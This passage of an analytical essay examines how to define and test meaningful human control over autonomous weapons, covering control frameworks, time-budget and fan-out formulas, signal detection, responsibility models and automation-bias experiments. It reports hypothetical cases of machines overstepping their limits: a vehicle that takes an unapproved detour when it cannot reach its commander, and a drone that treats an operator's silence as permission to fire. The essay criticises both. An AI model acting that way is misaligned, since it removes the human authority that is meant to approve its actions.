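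Some measures restrict the weapon by limiting its types of target, where and how long it operates, its effects, and what it does when it malfunctions. Others control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilian ships out of an exclusion zone or putting up fences and warning signs. The rest concern how people interact with the machine, and include supervision, the power to intervene, and training. The Geneva draft now contains several of these limits.

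Many of these measures have natural units, and if one is weak, another may need to be stronger. A weapon that operates for many hours needs a narrower range of targets and a smaller area, because civilians have more time to enter it. Restrictions on the weapon and its surroundings might occasionally be enough for a system that attacks only equipment. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons that target people are likely to need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and a sensor that detects heat or movement will not recognize the surrender.

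They give few numbers. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, they report, and a longer delay means less direct control. They also cite a staffing formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of people needed, $N_v$ the number of vehicles and $N_p$ the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. Three drones with one payload each would need 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 people. An inspector can easily count the people, but having enough of them doesn't prevent all seven from believing the same wrong label.

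Overall, the framework requires users to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where they use it, and to exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. It does not specify whether being right about the effects in 90% of cases would be enough, so others still have to set the thresholds for each weapon. At a workshop in Stockholm in 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC had experts work through fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air. The exercise suggested that no single combination of measures would fit every case.

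### Control as a sequence of decisions

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, tried to merge the many competing lists of criteria. Kwik collected statements about meaningful human control made between 2013 and 2021 by governments, campaigners, international organisations and scholars, and sorted them into five "facets", arranged in the order a commander would deal with them.

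The commander begins with awareness, which means understanding how the weapon works, what the area is like and how the two will affect each other. The commander then decides whether to use this weapon at all, a step called "weaponeering". If so, the commander applies context control by adjusting the weapon's settings, restricting the mission's time and area, and possibly keeping a live link to an operator. Kwik treats the remaining facets, predictability and accountability, as results of these steps. A commander who understands the weapon and has restricted it sensibly can predict roughly what it will do, and can't later claim not to have known.

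The order helps testers decide where to look for the cause of a failure. If commanders predict a weapon's strikes badly, the team can check whether they misunderstood the software or the terrain. Kwik also notes that tighter restrictions can make up for poor understanding, so a commander who finds a weapon's software baffling might let the weapon operate for ten minutes instead of two hours. Nobody has worked out how much tighter the restrictions must be to make up for a given lack of understanding.

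Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whatever its source, and looked for what the statements had in common. The framework is a good record of what people in the debate think control requires, but their agreement isn't evidence that commanders who follow the steps make better decisions. Kwik also leaves open how much transparency a weapon needs and how much intelligence about the area a commander must gather.

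### The operator or the whole lifecycle

Kwik's sources disagree most about the need for a live link. Some insist that people must take part in decisions in real time, while others deny that the law requires it. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute about where human judgement belongs.

One side places control with the operator. Winter (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, accepts that operators' involvement can vary but argues that the safest option is always to keep the weapon under their direct control and subject to their intervention. Sharkey's conditions also favour operator control. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, where people can judge a specific attack, although they do not demand a human decision on every target.

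The other side spreads judgement over designers, commanders and operators. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that people would ask whether the operator had meaningful control, but that they should also ask about the developers who built the drone and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas.

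This seems right but incomplete. Somebody decided that the drone would treat silence as permission, and better training for the operator would not have fixed that. Designers also influence judgement through the display. As Trabucco points out, an operator may react differently to "95 percent probability" of an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance of hitting civilians, although the odds are the same.

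Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved. They get tired, trust the machine too much and can't keep up with it, whereas developers choose its training data and commanders choose where to send it. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) argues that the usual picture of a fully autonomous weapon does not reflect military planning. The IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, has built its framework for defence systems around their lifecycle. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) offers five patterns for arranging control, arguing that the right arrangement depends on the setting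 and on the abilities of the people and machines available.

The main objection is that control spread across several stages can't be tested at the point of attack. Suppose the developers pass an audit of their data, the commander sets a sensible area and time limit, the operator holds a valid certificate, and the weapon still destroys the vegetable lorry. No one has failed a test. Trabucco makes this problem worse by neither locating control in any one stage nor saying that the stages together amount to control. A tester would have no rule for passing or failing the whole.

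If each stage has its own requirement, I think the lifecycle view can withstand this objection, but only if the complete arrangement must also pass a final test, however well it scores elsewhere. For a weapon with no live link, that test would have to assess the commander. A team could give commanders 40 simulated missions, let them choose the area and time limits, run each mission to the end and count the strikes on civilians.

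### Command instead of control

Some researchers would use the term "meaningful human command" instead of "control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adapts the advance care directive, in which patients tell doctors what to do if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write a similar "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous weapon.

Devitt's proposal is meant for machines that act too fast for people to follow, and for ones that do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. Commanders would prepare with simulations that slow down a cyber defence system or speed up a long undersea patrol to a human pace. Engineers could test whether a weapon obeys its directive, and whether the person who signed the directive can predict what it allows. Devitt leaves the operational limits to each directive.

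*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. A machine would act on its own within the commander's intent. In the paper's fictional example, an unmanned vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to send a notification and a recommendation if any detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends the message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

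Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, but a test engineer would have trouble scoring it. The 5% limit is an excellent requirement because it specifies a quantity and a threshold. However, the order did not cover a lost connection, and the vehicle responded by expanding its own freedom to act. That may be right for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient. An armed drone that followed the same logic might strike outside its permitted area because it had received no reply. Directive 3000.09 would instead require the drone to break off or wait for further input.

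Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability at the level of the military unit, with team-based controls and norms. This matches how armies work, but it strengthens the objection about testing, because an examiner can't test a unit's norms at a console as they could an individual operator. The intent itself needs a written rule for every limit, including one for what the machine does when it cannot contact anyone.

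### Two draft requirements

Sharkey's condition that the operator have "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" is one of the easier criteria to turn into a requirement. It implies a quantity, time, and leaves everything else open. Suppose that a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target and that the operator can divert it safely until 6 seconds before impact. If a bus drives into the target area 4 seconds after launch, there are 10 seconds in which to notice the bus, decide, press the button and wait for the signal to arrive. A draft might read:

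> Twenty trained operators shall each complete six simulated attacks in random order, during the third hour of a shift and with the longest signal delay expected in use. In three of the attacks, a bus shall enter the target area 4 seconds after launch. The other three shall be identical but without the bus. The missile shall begin to divert within 10 seconds of the bus's entry in at least 57 of the 60 attacks with a bus, and operators shall abort no more than 3 of the 60 without one.

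The 10-second threshold is not arbitrary, because it comes from the physics of the missile. The test includes attacks without a bus because an operator who aborted every attack would otherwise pass. The figure of 57 means accepting three destroyed buses in 60. An engineer cannot determine from any framework or calculation whether that is tolerable, so someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide.

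The tracking condition is harder to use because it names no quantity at all. It does imply a comparison, however: the decision should change when a morally relevant fact changes. In the running example, a tester could prepare pairs of nominations that are identical except for one such fact. One image shows a rocket launcher alone in a field, and its twin shows the same launcher with a group of children beside it. A draft might read:

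> The operator shall approve the lawful version and reject the unlawful one in at least 90 of 100 such pairs, shuffled among other nominations. The operator shall give both versions the same decision in at least 95 of 100 further pairs that differ only in the colour of the vehicle.

An operator who approves everything or rejects everything gets none of the first 100 pairs right. One who approves at random with probability $p$ gets each pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. This makes the test hard to pass by habit, such as by rejecting one nomination in twenty. The colour pairs would be useless on their own, because an operator who approves everything gets them all right.

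The engineer needs lawyers and commanders to agree on which facts matter and whether each one makes the attack unlawful. The test won't cover any facts they forget to include. The original condition also applies to people and software together, so if the software stopped nominating launchers whenever it detected children, the system would track the right reason even with the operator asleep. The testers must therefore show the operator both versions, even if the software would have withheld one.

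## Mathematical models of time, overrides and responsibility

The 10-second limit in the missile example came from a simple subtraction. Engineers can also use mathematical models to estimate how long an operator has to decide, how many weapons one person can supervise, how well that person tells right recommendations from wrong ones, and how much the person changes the outcome.

### How long the operator has

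A time budget is the number of seconds left for a human decision after everything else that must happen before impact. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 100 seconds, but the crew can't spend all of that time thinking. The ship must destroy the missile at a safe distance, its computers need time to process the radar track, the order takes time to reach the launcher, and the interceptor has to fly out. The time left is

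$$T = \frac{D - d}{v} - t_p - t_c - \frac{d}{u}$$

where $D$ is the detection distance, $d$ the shortest safe distance for the interception, $v$ the missile's speed, $u$ the interceptor's speed, $t_p$ the processing time and $t_c$ the communication time. Say that the safe distance is 6 kilometres, the interceptor flies at 600 metres per second, processing takes 15 seconds and communication takes 5. The missile reaches the 6-kilometre line after 80 seconds, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so the crew has 80 − 15 − 5 − 10 = 50 seconds.

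Because some of the delays are fixed, the budget shrinks by a larger proportion than the warning time. If the radar picks up the missile at 15 kilometres instead of 30, the warning time halves, but the budget falls from 50 seconds to zero. A missile flying at 900 metres per second makes the budget negative even if the radar detects it at 30 kilometres. Training could not give a crew time to approve that interception, so the only human decision that can matter is an earlier one, such as whether to switch the defence on.

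Designers can use the same arithmetic to identify an impractical requirement before anyone builds the console. In the running example, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, or 28.8 for each of the 1,000 nominations, so a minimum decision time of 20 seconds fits. But Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator who spent exactly 20 seconds on every nomination would already be busy for 69% of the shift, and one who needed 25 seconds would be busy for 87%. The requirement therefore leaves almost no extra time for hard cases, and the designers should probably give the operator fewer nominations.

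A time budget shows how many seconds an operator has, but not how many they use or how many a good decision takes. The operator may not even notice that there is a decision to make. Cummings and Mitchell estimate that operators can take from seconds to minutes to notice a problem after it starts. If the ship's crew notices the missile's track after 40 seconds, only 10 of the 50 seconds in the budget are left for the decision.

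### How many weapons one person can supervise

The time budget covers one threat and one decision. If the operator supervises several weapons, each may have to wait while the operator deals with another. Researchers on robots call the number that one person can manage "fan-out", a measure that Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed along with "neglect time". Its formula is

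$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator needs to restore it. If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5.

This calculation assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator has not noticed the problem:

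$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

With an average wait $WT$ of 30 seconds, the same operator can manage only 120/60 + 1 = 3 drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

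An operator who is free most of the time can still be busy when a weapon needs attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to do laboratory tasks, estimates that one person helping ten robots with test tubes would be busy about 31% of the time. If the robots need help at random moments, roughly one request in four will arrive while the person is dealing with another robot. The paper warns that its averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The problem is likely to be worse with weapons, because an enemy who jams one drone will probably jam all of them at once. *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues) used neglect times to predict the performance of robot teams, but only under assumptions of independence, which such an attack would violate.

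Engineers can measure the inputs to the formula. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for controlling fleets of drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including 5 that the researchers allowed for understanding the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. The researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military robot swarm, cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve robots.

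None of these numbers measures judgement, and the formula gives a higher fan-out when the operator thinks less. Suppose the 30 seconds in the drone example are for examining a target. If the operator instead presses "approve" after 2 seconds without examining it, the fan-out rises from 5 to 61. Giving a single order to several robots also raises the fan-out, because it spreads one interaction over all of them. That may be sensible when the order is to fly north, but if the operator spends 30 seconds approving ten different targets, each target gets 3 seconds of thought on average.

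Fan-out can therefore help set a maximum number of weapons per operator, but only once we know how long a sound decision takes. Cummings and Mitchell say that even their lower figure is an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

### Why an override rate is not enough

An override rate doesn't show which recommendations the operator rejects. It looks like more direct evidence of judgement because an operator who never rejects anything may not be checking.

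Two operators can have the same override rate but approve very different numbers of wrong targets. In the running example, the first operator rejects 60% of the 50 wrong nominations and 3% of the 950 right ones. On average, that is 30 correct rejections and 28.5 mistaken ones, or 58.5 in all, so the override rate is 5.85%. The second operator ignores the screen and rejects 5.85% of the nominations at random. Only about three of those rejections are correct, so the second operator approves about 47 wrong targets, compared with 20 for the first.

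Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish faint signals from noise, can tell these operators apart. Here the "signal" is a wrong nomination. The operator's sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of wrong nominations the operator rejects and $F$ is the share of right ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(50\%)$ is zero. The first operator has a d′ of $z(60\%) - z(3\%)$ = 0.25 − (−1.88), or about 2.1. The second rejects both kinds equally often and has a d′ of zero.

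An override rate on its own therefore can't serve as a requirement. Under the 5% minimum in the running example, an operator who catches 49 of the 50 wrong nominations and makes no other mistake fails with an override rate of 4.9%, while the operator who rejects at random passes. The rate also depends on the software. If an update reduced the wrong nominations from 50 to 20, a perfect operator would reject only 2% of nominations.

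Sensitivity alone isn't enough either, because two equally perceptive people can still disagree about how much doubt justifies a rejection. The theory calls this the threshold, and the best one depends on the cost of each error:

$$\beta = \frac{1 - p}{p} \times \frac{C_R}{C_A}$$

Here $p$ is the share of nominations that are wrong, $C_R$ is the loss from rejecting a correct one and $C_A$ is the loss from approving a wrong one. The operator should reject a nomination when what they see would be more than $\beta$ times as likely if the nomination were wrong as if it were correct.

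If 5% of nominations are wrong and both errors are equally bad, $\beta$ is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the operator should reject a nomination only on strong evidence that it is wrong. If approving an attack on the vegetable lorry is 19 times as bad as letting a rocket launcher go, $\beta$ falls to 1. This table shows what an operator with the first operator's d′ would do as the relative severity of the two errors changes, assuming that the evidence is normally distributed.

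| Cost of approving a wrong target, relative to rejecting a right one | Wrong nominations caught, of 50 | Right nominations rejected, of 950 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19 | 7 | 2.6% |
| 3.3 times | 30 | 28.5 | 5.85% |
| 19 times | 43 | 136 | 17.9% |
| 100 times | 48 | 367 | 41.5% |

The person's eyesight, training and screen are the same in every row. Only the assumed harm from each error differs, yet the best override rate ranges from under 3% to over 40%. An engineer therefore can't choose a correct rate without knowing how bad each error is, which is for commanders and lawyers to decide. They may well dislike putting a number on a civilian's life, but if they don't, the operator's decisions will still imply one. The operator who catches 30 errors is acting as if approving a wrong target were about 3.3 times as bad as losing a right one.

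*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI advice generally, arguing that accuracy and agreement rates hide how a system's design shifts people's thresholds. The best threshold also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is.

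A limit on automation bias can fail if it covers only one kind of error. The running example allows the operator to approve no more than 5 of the 50 wrong nominations. The operator with a d′ of 2.1 could meet this limit by being more suspicious, but would then also reject about 187 right nominations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar danger in European law, which requires the makers of some AI systems to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias. Makers might comply by encouraging overseers to reject too much. The paper adds that too many rejections may still suit the law's purpose better than too few, because human oversight is meant to reduce risks from AI.

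The better requirement has two limits. For example, the operator must catch at least 45 of the 50 wrong nominations and reject no more than 3% of the right ones. Operators can't meet both limits just by adjusting their threshold, because together the limits require a d′ of about 3.2. If they can't reach that, the designers have to improve the training or the screen.

Signal detection still has limits as a test of judgement. It needs seeded errors, and the result depends on which ones the testers plant. An operator may have a d′ of 3 when the wrong nominations are buses and a d′ of 1 when they are lorries with pipes on the roof. d′ also doesn't show how the operator spotted the errors. If the planted images were slightly blurrier than the others, an operator could score well without looking at the vehicles.

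### How much the person changes the outcome

Signal detection measures how good the operator's decisions are, but not whether the operator makes any difference to the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a measure of this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), with an autonomous weapon system as their main example. By responsibility they mean a person's actual causal contribution to an outcome, as distinct from their duties or legal liability. They assume that control can't be meaningful if the person has no causal effect, so they suggest that their measure can also show how meaningful human control is.

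The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of zero. When the machine labels an object and the person decides whether to attack, the person's share of responsibility is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

where $Y$ is the machine's label and $X$ is the person's decision. $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the decision before we see the label, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the label lets us predict every decision, nothing remains and the person's share is zero. If the label tells us nothing about the decision, the share is 100%.

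The running example needs a change before the formula works, because the operator there sees only nominations. When the label never varies, it can't predict anything, and anyone who rejects even one nomination gets a share of 100%. Suppose instead that the operator also reviews 1,000 objects that the software has labelled "not a target", and can choose to attack them. The operator overrides 5.85% of the labels of each kind. Half of all the objects end up attacked, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Once we know the label, the remaining uncertainty is

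$$-0.0585 \log_2 0.0585 - 0.9415 \log_2 0.9415 \approx 0.32 \text{ bits}$$

and the operator's share is 32%.

A careful operator and one who overrides at random would get the same figure, because the formula includes the labels and the decisions but not whether the targets were real. Someone who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each object would get 100%. The measure therefore has the same weakness as the override rate when used to score observed behaviour.

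Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in the theoretical version of the model by assuming a rational operator, who knows how accurate the machine is and weights its label correctly. They prove that this operator's share decreases as the machine's d′ increases, and increases with the operator's own d′. In their calculations, the share is below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times as high. The share is larger if the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. When the machine's d′ is three times the operator's, the share increases from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

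The model also gives the same result whether the person must approve each attack or can only veto it, because it ignores time and the person receives the same information in both cases. A real operator with two seconds to object is in a weaker position than one whose approval the weapon needs before attacking.

The model also assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. In the running example, the operator may well be looking at the same image that the software analysed. If the pipes on the lorry's roof fool both, the operator adds less protection than the model predicts.

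### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with real behaviour. Sixty students played factory quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items were usually longer, and the overlap in length between the two groups was set to give each student a d′ of either 1 or 2.3. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. Each student made 100 decisions with a poor machine and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 with each were for learning.

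| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were mostly close, except where weak students used the good machine. These students should have followed it almost every time, but they contributed nearly four times the predicted share to the decisions. This made their decisions worse, with a d′ of 2.0 instead of the 2.3 they would have reached by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. The researchers attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

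In a second experiment, 30 other students had a d′ of 1 and used two machines, each with a d′ of 2.3. One machine was set to weight errors as the students did, and the students' share was again much higher than predicted, at 43% instead of 12%. The other was set to put so much weight on avoiding missed defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The students relied on it much less, and their share rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

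Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, but a correlation only shows that the numbers rise and fall together. It can be high even when some predictions are wrong by more than 30 percentage points. The largest errors came in the condition most like a very capable weapon with a less capable operator. The participants were students judging rectangles, and they received immediate feedback on every decision, which a weapon operator would rarely get.

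The students had a fairly good sense of their own contribution, and their average ratings correlated with the measured shares at 0.94. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weak students rated their responsibility at 2.5 with the good machine and 4.3 with the poor one. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who has heard that a targeting system is excellent might therefore feel less responsible before making any decisions.

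### Is a share near zero a flaw or a finding?

As a machine becomes more accurate, a sensible operator has fewer reasons to overrule it. The machine's label then predicts almost every decision, so $H(X \mid Y)$ approaches zero. $H(X)$ does not, because the operator still has to decide about a mixture of targets and other objects. The operator's share therefore approaches zero even if the machine cannot fire without approval, since an operator who approves whenever the machine labels an object a target adds no information.

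*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case like this at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. The sensor is right 99.975% of the time. If it is wrong, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to check an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production. Operators thought they could guess correctly from memory 90% of the time, but even at that accuracy, a container they suspect is full has only a 0.225% chance of being full. Obeying the sensor then costs about 11 shekels on average, and checking costs about 748. An operator who minimizes expected cost therefore always obeys the sensor, so the human share of responsibility is zero.

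The researchers then asked five people at the dairy about a scenario in which a false alarm had ruined some 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought that the worker bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to show how common such blame is, but the case illustrates the danger of putting someone in charge of a decision that they have no good reason to change.

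The result of zero is a valid finding about causal contribution. If operators have no information that the machine lacks, their approval is not a safeguard, however often they give it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile, and the model supports them on this point.

But using the share as a score for judgement would be a serious mistake. Suppose the software improves until it mislabels only one in a thousand objects of each kind, and the operator catches every error. This operator's judgement is perfect, but the formula gives a share of about 1% because the errors are rare. A pass mark of 20% would fail this operator and pass the one who overrides 5.85% of labels at random.

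The dairy operator's zero share also depends on the cost of flushing a full container. If that cost were more than about 333,000 shekels, the operator would do better to climb the ladder and check whenever they suspected a false alarm, and their share would no longer be zero. When an error kills a lorry driver, a check that changes one decision in a thousand may be far more valuable than its share of the entropy indicates.

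### Judging a single strike

The share is an average over many decisions, so it can't show whether an operator acted well in one attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for single decisions. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew and how serious each possible error would be.

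In one worked case, a machine with a d′ of 2.0 reports a signal, and its report alone makes a signal 72% likely. The operator has a d′ of only 1.5, but the operator's observation alone would put the chance of a signal at 1%. Combining both sources gives a best estimate of about 8%. The operator overrules the machine, but the machine was right. By these measures, nearly 80% of the information came from the operator, and the decision was entirely reasonable even though it led to a loss.

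*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes an alternative measure of responsibility based on causal models. It treats the failure to make a correct decision as the unwanted outcome, and it accounts for people who may have changed a system to save money or work faster. Unlike the entropy formula, it requires the investigator to say what the correct decision would have been.

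Applying Douer and Meyer's measures to the vegetable lorry would require knowing what the operator saw, how reliable such observations usually are, and how accurate the operator believed the software to be. A log that records only "approved" and a time contains none of this. Even with a complete record, the measure of reasonableness depends on how bad the operator considered each error, so it could rate as perfectly reasonable an operator who thought a dead civilian hardly mattered.

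## Experiments on operators who supervise automation

A formula can score an operator's decisions, but it can't predict how often people will follow a machine that is wrong. Psychologists began measuring this in the 1990s with people in simulated cockpits, and a few researchers have since run similar experiments on tasks involving missiles and enemy aircraft.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

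*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They steered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

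Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six leaves 59%.) Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong, and only one student disobeyed all six.

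These students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed it when it was wrong. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who thought wrong instructions were more common obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor substitute for planting wrong instructions and counting how many the students obeyed.

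The aid also improved overall accuracy. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) cited what appears to be the same experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but an airline might reasonably prefer the higher total. With a weapon, a tester who checks only total accuracy will approve the aid without noticing that it has introduced a new kind of mistake. In the running example, software could increase the number of correct decisions and still cause the lorry driver's death.

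Skitka's aid kept working throughout, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested people with one that failed. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, they gave people an expert system (software that recommends decisions) for a navigation task and measured how quickly they made decisions after it failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer. Endsley and Kiris thought people had lost their grasp of the situation probably because they had switched from working things out to watching. They found that this loss depended heavily on how much control the operator had kept.

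This matters for any weapon that can request operator input partway through a mission, as Directive 3000.09 allows. The operator has to regain an understanding of the situation before judging anything, so an engineer should subtract the time this takes from the time budget too.

### West Point cadets and an AI adviser

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by comparing the wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

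In most rounds an adviser then gave an answer, and the cadet could keep or change their own. The screen described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. In fact, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

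The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow the AI when it was wrong. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. They also report lower figures of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, but these seem to be percentages of all easy rounds with an AI adviser, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. The 702 people played five easy rounds each, and about four in nine of those had an AI adviser, which makes roughly 1,560 rounds, close to the published total of 1,592.

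Even these figures leave out some errors. When a cadet misidentified the aircraft and the AI then made the same mistake, the researchers did not count the error as automation bias because the AI had not changed the cadet's answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. Such rejections matter because an operator who ignores good advice lets real rocket launchers escape. But if only half the rounds had correct advice, these rates mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch. If it does, we learn little from it about whether cadets distrust AI.

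It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public. They still did better after adjustment for both differences and for age, sex and trust in AI, so something else about West Point, plausibly military training, may have helped. However, the cadets were volunteers from one course, and ChatGPT was released during the three years between the surveys, so these factors may also have contributed.

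Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets behaved reasonably, but the description contained no real information because both advisers were equally unreliable. Real operators may also relax when they hear that a targeting system has passed its tests, which is justified only if the tests were good.

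### Does knowing about AI help?

The public data came from a larger experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested about 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would fall somewhere in between.

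Each person received a score from 0 to 1 for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In the study's model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those with middle scores and 16% for those with the highest score.

The last figure is doubtful. In the model, a person's score $x$ changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by

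$$1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

The formula rises from 20% at a score of 0 to a peak of 25% at about 0.42, then falls to 16% at a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. The highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing. Very few people scored near the top, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Much more data therefore supports the rise from low to middling knowledge than the fall after it.

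The switching curve also doesn't isolate automation bias, because it counts people who used the AI well, by changing a wrong answer to a right one, together with people who made the opposite mistake. Horowitz and Kahn do report one result about accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

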